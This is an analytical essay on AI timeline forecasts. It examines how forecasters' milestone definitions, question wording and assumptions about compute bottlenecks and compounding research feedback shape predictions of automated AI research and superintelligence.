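The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts often and explains its revisions, so readers can separate changes in definition from changes in opinion. It has changed its headline milestone twice since *AI 2027*.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Superhuman coder | | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
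| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The automated coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder, so the dates of Lifland's forecasts for the two aren't directly comparable. If the difference is worth about half a year, as Lifland and Jurkovic's earlier estimates suggest, the original forecast of 2030 for the superhuman coder was equivalent to about the start of 2030 for the automated coder. Lifland's April 2026 forecast was therefore still somewhat later than the original, although the dates alone suggest that Lifland became more cautious and then returned to it. The change of milestone also made the delay in January look smaller than it was.

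Most of that delay came from a real change of opinion. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, in large part because its makers expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated.

The revision in April 2026 is harder to classify. The project was then using the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo (2026) reduced the required length from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. He also lowered his estimate of the task length's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

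A simple calculation separates the two changes. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks at the start, and a working year has 2,000 hours.

| Task length required | Months needed if it doubles every 5.5 months | Months needed if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 69 | 50 |
| 1 year | 60 | 44 |

Together, the two changes save 25 months. The lower requirement accounts for six to nine of them, depending on which change comes first. Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half, because the full model is more complicated and allows the doublings to speed up. But the example suggests that the lower requirement accounted for perhaps a quarter to a third of the revision.

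The project still defined the automated coder in the same way. Kokotajlo had changed only the estimate of how capable an AI must be to meet that definition, so this was a change of mind rather than of definition. However, for anyone who had taken "three-year coding tasks" as the definition, the new forecast was about a different event.

The requirement was a weak part of the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite task length corresponded to the automated coder. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that one parameter, which controls how quickly the doublings speed up, could move the model's date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, a much bigger effect than any of the changes in wording had.

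In August the AI Futures Project therefore gave most weight to a different method, based on how many times faster AI makes the company's coders. If *U* is the present uplift in coding, *V* is the uplift that corresponds to the automated coder, and *D* is the time in which *U* − 1 doubles, the wait is

wait = D × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo put *U* at 2, *V* at 20 and *D* at five months. These values give about 21 months, or a date in May 2028. The project's full model implies a *V* of 32 in the median case, which would delay the milestone by less than four months. Forecasters who agree on the trend will therefore give similar dates even if they disagree about *V*. Brendan Halstead, the third author, was less confident than the model and gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

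By November, AI's progress had made these forecasts outdated. After reading METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The project's definition requires such a system to also be an automated coder, so their forecasts for coding moved earlier too. The team had changed their minds without making the milestone easier to reach. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. Their different methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz put the chance of it arriving in 2027 a little below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

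Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 for the scenario in *AI 2027* because it was their most likely single year, but their medians were later. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the rest to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029. If this forecaster later announced a median of 2029, careless readers would see a two-year delay even though the forecast had not changed. The title of the team's November post says that the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all", which sounds like a return to *AI 2027*, but they had become more confident since writing the scenario. By November 2026 they thought a superhuman AI researcher more likely than not to arrive in 2027.

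Forecasts also depend on what the forecaster assumes about politics. The original forecast for the superhuman coder assumed no slowdown by governments or companies. The project's later documents implied that its dates allowed for such slowdowns, although some of the authors were assuming there would be none. They did not settle until August 2026 on forecasting what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose someone thinks a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a deliberate slowdown, and a 30% chance that a slowdown will prevent it from arriving by then. The overall probability is 42%, so this person would call the milestone likely if asked to assume no slowdown, but unlikely if asked to allow for one.

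### How public questions are worded

On public forecasting sites such as Metaculus, someone eventually has to decide whether a predicted event happened, so a question's exact wording matters more than in a survey or a blog post. One of the best-known Metaculus questions, opened in 2020, is when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". To count, a single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, score highly on exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

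The forecasts on this question aren't suited to predicting when AI might start improving itself, though people sometimes use them that way. An AI could replace every researcher at a leading company without being able to build the car, and a system could meet all four conditions without being much good at choosing experiments.

The result could also depend on how a judge interprets the word "unified". Under the question's terms, a unified system can't be simply cobbled together from subsystems that specialize in the different tasks. Suppose a language model passes the written tests and directs a separate robot-control model to build the car. It can explain its answers and describe its progress on the car, which are listed in the question as signs of a unified system, so one judge could accept the demonstration. A stricter judge could reject it because two models had been joined together for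 the occasion.

Requiring a public announcement also matters, because companies may not announce a system as soon as they build it. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a company would develop a superhuman coder internally. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected AI labs to keep models that could do AI research internal, and a fifth expected labs to release them to the public. Suppose a company builds a superhuman AI researcher in November 2027 and announces it the following March. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance for 2027 would have a squared error of 0.09 if the question was about development, but 0.49 if it was about an announcement.

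Questions about replacement are especially hard to judge because the event may be hypothetical. In their November post, Lifland and colleagues describe the superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI alone than the world's best researchers without AI. No company will face that choice, so someone writing a public question would need a substitute, such as a company's statement, a panel's verdict or a measured change in output. Each could give a different answer.

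A simpler question is whether AI will automate AI research at a leading company by the end of 2027. Suppose that in December 2027 one such company has an unreleased AI that can write all of the company's code and run all of its experiments. The AI chooses experiments only as well as a median researcher, and staff still approve the large ones. The company reveals this in March 2028.

| Wording | Yes, if it means | No, if it means |
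|---|---|---|
| "automate" | AI could do the work | People no longer take part |
| "AI research" | Coding and running experiments | Choosing them as well as the best researchers do |
| "by the end of 2027" | The company had the AI by then | The public knew about it by then |

A judge who took the second meaning of any one of these would answer no, even if the other two were generous.

Forecasters know this can happen, and it affects their answers. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that AI will be able to do the research by the deadline, but gives only a 10% chance that the company will have removed its people from the work. If the judge is equally likely to use either interpretation of "automate", the forecaster should answer 50%. On the site this would look like great uncertainty about AI, although most of it is about which interpretation the judge will use.

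## What forecasters still dispute once the definition is fixed

### The same question, different answers

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten "superforecasters" the same carefully worded question. The experts had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI progress, and the superforecasters had outstanding records at predicting events of all kinds.

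Forecasters had to estimate how likely it was that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be three times the earlier pace. If Anthropic's old estimate of 35-fold growth a year in that earlier period is right, effective compute would have to grow almost two billion-fold in two years.

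The experts' median answer was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. But both groups doubted that companies would add computing power much faster, and both thought better post-training was the most likely source of an acceleration.

The forecasters then answered again, this time assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only slightly, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose much more, to 18%. If a threefold acceleration can't happen without that skill, the superforecasters' two medians imply a 44% chance that AI will acquire it in time, and the experts' imply 98%. These estimates are rough, because a group's medians don't have to be consistent with each other as one person's probabilities do. But they suggest that the groups disagreed more about whether such an AI would exist than about how it would affect the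 pace of research.

The forecasters also disagreed more when they supposed that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. A sceptic could distrust the panel, or could accept its verdict and still expect something else to hold research back.

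The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the world outside the labs. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. Part of the gap still came from definitions, because most experts took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence and the superforecasters were split on that. There were only 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so another sample could easily have given different medians.

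Anthropic's own forecast provides a second case. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Ryan Greenblatt made this checkable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in the autumn of 2025. In Greenblatt's version, powerful AI could do three things:

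- advance AI research without human help, at least about as fast as people would
- do virtually all the remote research and development work of any one company, in most scientific fields
- do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, though perhaps only a quarter of them at once

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. Greenblatt read Anthropic's wording as a probability of about 50%, while his own estimate was 6%.

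The 6% was based mainly on the trend in METR's time horizon, which implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour tasks half of the time. That is a long way from automating research. But AI easily beat the trend. By the spring of 2026, Todd put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours and guessed that Mythos Preview's was about 40.

Greenblatt also expected AI to make research engineers at AI companies 1.75 times as productive by the end of 2026, and gave a tenfold gain a 15% chance. Nobody has measured exactly this gain, but Greenblatt calculated that engineers working ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster. Lifland and colleagues inferred the same 70% speed-up from METR's assessment of Anthropic. If they are right, and AI had helped mainly with engineering, the outcome was close to the tenfold gain that Greenblatt had considered possible but unlikely. The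 AI Futures Project did worse, because as late as August the most aggressive of its model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 70% or more by November.

The 6% could still be right, because a forecaster can badly underestimate the speed-up and still be right about the milestone. In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt says how his forecast would change if engineers were working three times as fast by June 2026. His median date for full automation of AI research would move to about mid-2029, and his median for powerful AI would be the start of 2031. His chance of powerful AI by early 2027 would rise only to about 15%.

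### Dividing the disagreement

When two forecasters each give dates for the same two milestones, we can estimate how much of the spread comes from the milestone and how much from the forecaster. Few people have published enough dates for this comparison. Cotra and Greenblatt come closest, and the table shows their spring 2026 forecasts in decimal years.

| | Parity in AI research | Parity in producing AI, hardware included | Average |
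|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2030.0 | 2032.5 | 2031.3 |
| Greenblatt | 2031.0 | 2034.8 | 2032.9 |
| Average | 2030.5 | 2033.7 | 2032.1 |

Changing the milestone moves the average date by a little over three years, and changing the forecaster moves it by less than two. Statisticians usually compare such effects by squaring each date's distance from the overall average, adding up the squares, and dividing the total among the sources of variation. By that measure, the milestone accounts for 76% of the spread and the forecaster for 21%. The remaining 3% arises because the gap between milestones is longer for one forecaster than for the other.

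Another pair of forecasts, by contrast, differs by several years on similar milestones. The November 2026 forecasts by Lifland and colleagues suggest medians of roughly mid-2027 for a superhuman AI researcher and the start of 2028 for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Greenblatt's dates for the nearest equivalents were early 2031 and mid-2034.

| Pair | Due to the milestone | Due to the forecaster | Due to gaps of different length |
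|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Greenblatt | 76% | 21% | 3% |
| Lifland and colleagues, and Greenblatt | 13% | 80% | 7% |

Some of that 80% reflects differences in the evidence available, because Lifland and colleagues wrote just after METR's assessment and Greenblatt wrote eight months before it. The forecasters also aren't independent. Greenblatt helped with the modelling for Cotra's November post, and Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland all commented on Greenblatt's post about Anthropic. People who share models tend to give similar dates, which makes the forecaster seem less important than it is in the wider debate. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, isn't in either table.

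No single percentage of the disagreement comes from definitions, because the share depends on which milestones are chosen for the table. Adding an easy or very distant milestone would raise the share attributed to definitions even if no forecaster changed their mind. Forecasters who think alike can seem to disagree mainly because they are dating different events, but settling on one event will still leave those who think differently years apart.

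### Is the gap itself a forecast?

A more basic objection to this arithmetic is that the two sources can't be separated. The time between two milestones depends on how fast AI progresses after the first, and forecasters dispute how fast that will be.

Suppose two hypothetical forecasters agree on what both milestones mean, and that the later one lies six years of progress beyond the earlier one at the old pace. One expects AI to be progressing 12 times as fast by then, which makes the gap six months. The other expects it to be progressing twice as fast, which makes the gap three years. So the first will think that arguing over definitions is a waste of time, while the second will think it essential.

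The objection is correct about the length of the gap, so part of what appears in the tables as an effect of the milestone comes from a shared guess about speed. Fixing definitions is still useful when two people use one name for different milestones. Agreeing on what the name means removes that misunderstanding, however long the gap is, but it doesn't settle the dispute about speed.

Asking forecasters about the wait directly would isolate that dispute. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey that did this. Respondents assumed that human-level machine intelligence existed, then estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30. The overall medians were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30, but respondents disagreed even under this shared assumption. The medians were 15% and 90% in the AGI group,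 one of two the survey classed as theoretical, and 5% and 50% in the TOP100 group, one of two it classed as technical.

The same split exists among people who have seen labs start using AI in their research. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes one camp that sees this use as a sign that full automation is coming, perhaps with a rapid acceleration, and another that sees it as a mundane extension of existing tools. The two camps disagree on four questions of fact.

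### Whether experiments need more chips

If testing ideas matters as much as having them, research at a company with brilliant AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips will soon stop speeding up. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, and data in 5. Some of those who mentioned computing power thought companies could solve the problem by building more, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

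Economists have tried to measure how well labour can substitute for chips. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how labs responded to changes in the relative prices of the two, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. A lab could settle the question by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers or more chips, but this would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the chips, and with both.

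Anthropic's doubled pace is the best evidence against a severe bottleneck, and Davidson counts it against the most extreme view. But it doesn't test the view Davidson finds more plausible, that chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, returns to the argument that extra chips for experiments explain much of the acceleration. By Greenblatt's formulas, a lab with twice its expected chips for experiments would improve its models 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI, and Anthropic would have needed nearly eight times its expected chips to double its pace with chips alone. Extra chips could therefore explain a good part of the acceleration, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

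A different bottleneck would appear only later. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some new methods may therefore pay off only in bigger training runs. In an extreme version of this idea, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training computation,

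capability = min(A, T) × T

In a simple example, algorithm quality and training compute both start at 1, giving a capability of 1. Doubling algorithm quality alone changes nothing, while doubling both raises capability to 4. If capability worked this way, AI researchers could keep producing better algorithms that the company lacked the compute to use. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less worrying explanation, which is that researchers found methods suited to large runs because companies kept making runs larger. If runs stopped growing, researchers might look for other methods.

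If chips do matter this much, so does local opposition to data centres, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

### Whether ideas run out faster than AI improves

Software progress can sustain its own acceleration only if AI adds research effort faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find, that is, if *f* exceeds *d*. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI is different, using a three-part calculation based on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

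Algorithmic efficiency and research effort each roughly tripled every year, which gives an estimated return to research of 1. Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. To sustain the pace, that 7-point gain must triple research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which is 9% a point compounded over 16 points. At that rate, 7 points would raise research effort 1.9-fold, not threefold, so progress would slow without more chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise, but METR's note on the paper calls the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most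 uncertain step.

The table repeats the calculation with later self-reports, assuming that Anthropic's models gained 15 index points per year before October 2025 and 29 in the year after. Those rates come from Anthropic's own index, AECI, whose points may not match those on the public index.

| Period | Reported productivity gain at start and end | Points gained | Extra effort per point |
|---|---|---|---|
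| February to October 2025 | 1 to 1.3 | 10 | 3% |
| October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.3 to 12 | 29 | 8% |
| Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | | | 15% |

The feedback seems to have grown much stronger, as Lifland and colleagues also concluded, but it is still about half as strong as it needs to be. These figures also overstate its strength, because they count a gain in researchers' productivity as an equal gain in research effort, even though research also depends on chips.

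The 15% threshold is uncertain. Another estimate in the same paper is that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. Using that estimate cuts the threshold to 7%, which today's feedback would meet. However, tenfold growth doesn't fit the paper's other numbers. Combined with the usual growth in training computation, it would have raised scores by about 25 points a year, but Anthropic's models gained about 15. A threshold well above 7% is therefore more believable.

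The self-reports are even weaker evidence. The figure of 12 comes from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff chose emoji reactions to show how much the latest model sped them up. Tadepalli argues that even a speedup of 7 times would have absurd implications. Under Greenblatt's weights, a company whose researchers worked 7 times as fast would rather lose 91% of the chips it uses for experiments, or 98% of its researchers, than give up its AI.

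OpenAI asked its own researchers to make this kind of choice. To use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour uplift of only about 1.3, enough to make overall progress 10% to 12% faster. But GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, so the answers measure only the gain from newer models. If GPT-5.2 had already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total uplift from AI would be about 2.

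Asking people to choose between real resources is probably better than an emoji poll, because it makes them consider what they would lose. If the true gain at Anthropic in October 2026 was 4 instead of 12, the extra effort per point over the previous year falls from 8% to 4%.

Forecasters who doubt the uplift still have to explain the acceleration. Davidson points out that if AI added less labour than people think, and neither hiring nor chips for experiments sped up much, then each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than expected. That would also make the feedback stronger. Anyone who accepts that the pace has doubled has to raise their estimate of at least one link in the feedback loop or find another input that grew faster.

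### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

A model can practise a task millions of times if a program can check its answers, but it can't practise this way when the task is deciding which experiment should get a month of a lab's computing time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence on research automation mixed partly for this reason, since researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm helped.

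Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability and found clear acceleration in three: the public capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. It found no acceleration in the fourth, which is based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, which is not how companies have been training them.

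We would expect this result if training on checkable tasks improved little else. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change. WeirdML problems also have checkable answers, so the result supports the claim that gains depend on training conditions more than the claim that judgement in particular has lagged.

In 15 of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them said instead that AI can produce any number of ideas but has trouble telling the good ones from the bad. One doctoral student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical.

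Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Some of them acknowledged that committed believers tend to leave academia for these companies. Sceptics pointed out that the companies have a reason to exaggerate, because they need to impress investors. Academics described a culture in which criticism earns respect and talk of an intelligence explosion can make a person look like a crank. Both sides have reasons to be biased, so the split is weak evidence of who is right. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and they did so in August and September 2025, before the coding agents of 2026.

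Direct comparisons of research ability don't clearly favour either side. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in AI's taste and execution. In company tests, models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but did badly at complex debugging.

Tadepalli thinks the step from superhuman AI research to mastery of other fields matters more. An AI that is superhuman at AI research might still lack the data to master medicine, management or law, because companies have to collect that data in the world. Lifland and colleagues treat this step as more AI research, so evidence of faster research brings forward the forecast dates for both. METR's assessment concerned how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Tadepalli is right that it provides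 no evidence about this step, but that means it doesn't count against a quick transition either. Cunningham and colleagues describe one way a quick transition could happen. A system that only optimizes benchmarks might discover how models can learn from far fewer examples, which would help with everything.

### Whether one doubling leads to another

In November 2026 Cotra went beyond the claim that AI had doubled Anthropic's pace. Better models speed up researchers more, and those researchers then make better models sooner. If this compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

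A simplified illustration, which isn't Cotra's own model, shows why the conclusion is so dramatic. A step is the amount of progress that used to take two years. Anthropic took one step between October 2025 and October 2026. In the table, the pace either stays constant from then on or doubles again after every step.

| Step | Months if the pace stays doubled | Months if each step doubles the pace again |
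|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to October 2026 | 12 | 12 |
| Next step | 12 | 6 |
| The one after | 12 | 3 |
| The one after that | 12 | 1.5 |

The three steps after October 2026 take three years at a steady pace, but less than 11 months if the pace compounds. With compounding, all the steps to superintelligence fit within 12 months, however many there are. But AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the doubled pace, and the extrapolation requires the pace to keep increasing.

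An acceleration can also happen once and then stop. Suppose two processes each account for half of training costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and making it 100 times as efficient raises the overall gain only to 1.98 times. While efficiency was rising, the lab would look just like one at the start of an intelligence explosion.

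The last big acceleration seems to have been of this kind. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to its measures, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity, and tested how well each predicted later results. Across the three measures that had accelerated, a pair of straight lines fit best. Reasoning models had brought a one-time jump and then a trend two to three times as steep, with no sign that it had to keep steepening. On any single measure, though, several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well. AI also did little to cause that acceleration, which makes it an imperfect guide to one driven by AI.

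In the spring of 2026 Todd listed four explanations for the jump at Mythos Preview: a fluke, an unusually large training run, agentic skills that had begun to generalize, and AI feedback. Todd thought the first two most plausible, and proposed checking whether the next one or two big models were also above the trend. They were, at least inside Anthropic, and METR found that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. Both explanations Todd favoured are therefore less plausible now, but a steeper trend doesn't by itself mean that progress is compounding.

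Davidson's reply to the METR assessment argues that the evidence strongly suggests full automation of AI research will come sooner. It argues that the evidence only moderately raises the chance that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because chips could still become the constraint. Davidson thinks this "could still go either way" and is less bullish than Lifland and colleagues. Mowshowitz takes the short extrapolation very seriously but notes that the estimates could be wrong, a bottleneck could appear, or the results could matter less than people expect.

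Lifland and colleagues can forecast a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 just by extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration. Whether the feedback compounds matters much more for what happens afterwards, so a person could accept their date for automated research but reject Cotra's extrapolation.

Tadepalli cites evidence from outside Anthropic against compounding. Google DeepMind's newest Gemini models had largely caught up on public benchmarks by November 2026, whereas DeepMind should have fallen further behind that year if better internal models gave a lab a growing lead. This counts against the leader pulling away permanently, but less against compounding itself, because a lab can catch up by learning from its rivals or by using AI to help with its own research. Tadepalli concedes that a gap between the labs' unreleased models probably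 remains.

Past accuracy doesn't help much in choosing which forecasters to believe. When Epoch AI checked forecasts of AI progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had done about as well as those who expected it later, with a difference too small to mean anything in favor of the second group. Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmarks and still disagree about whether AI research will speed itself up.

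That disagreement should show up in Anthropic's own index fairly soon. Between October 2026 and April 2027, the company's best model should gain about 15 points if the pace stays doubled, or about 29 if it doubles again, as in the illustration. Another jump like the one at Mythos Preview could make the difference hard to see for a few months, and outsiders can check only if Anthropic publishes scores for models it hasn't released.
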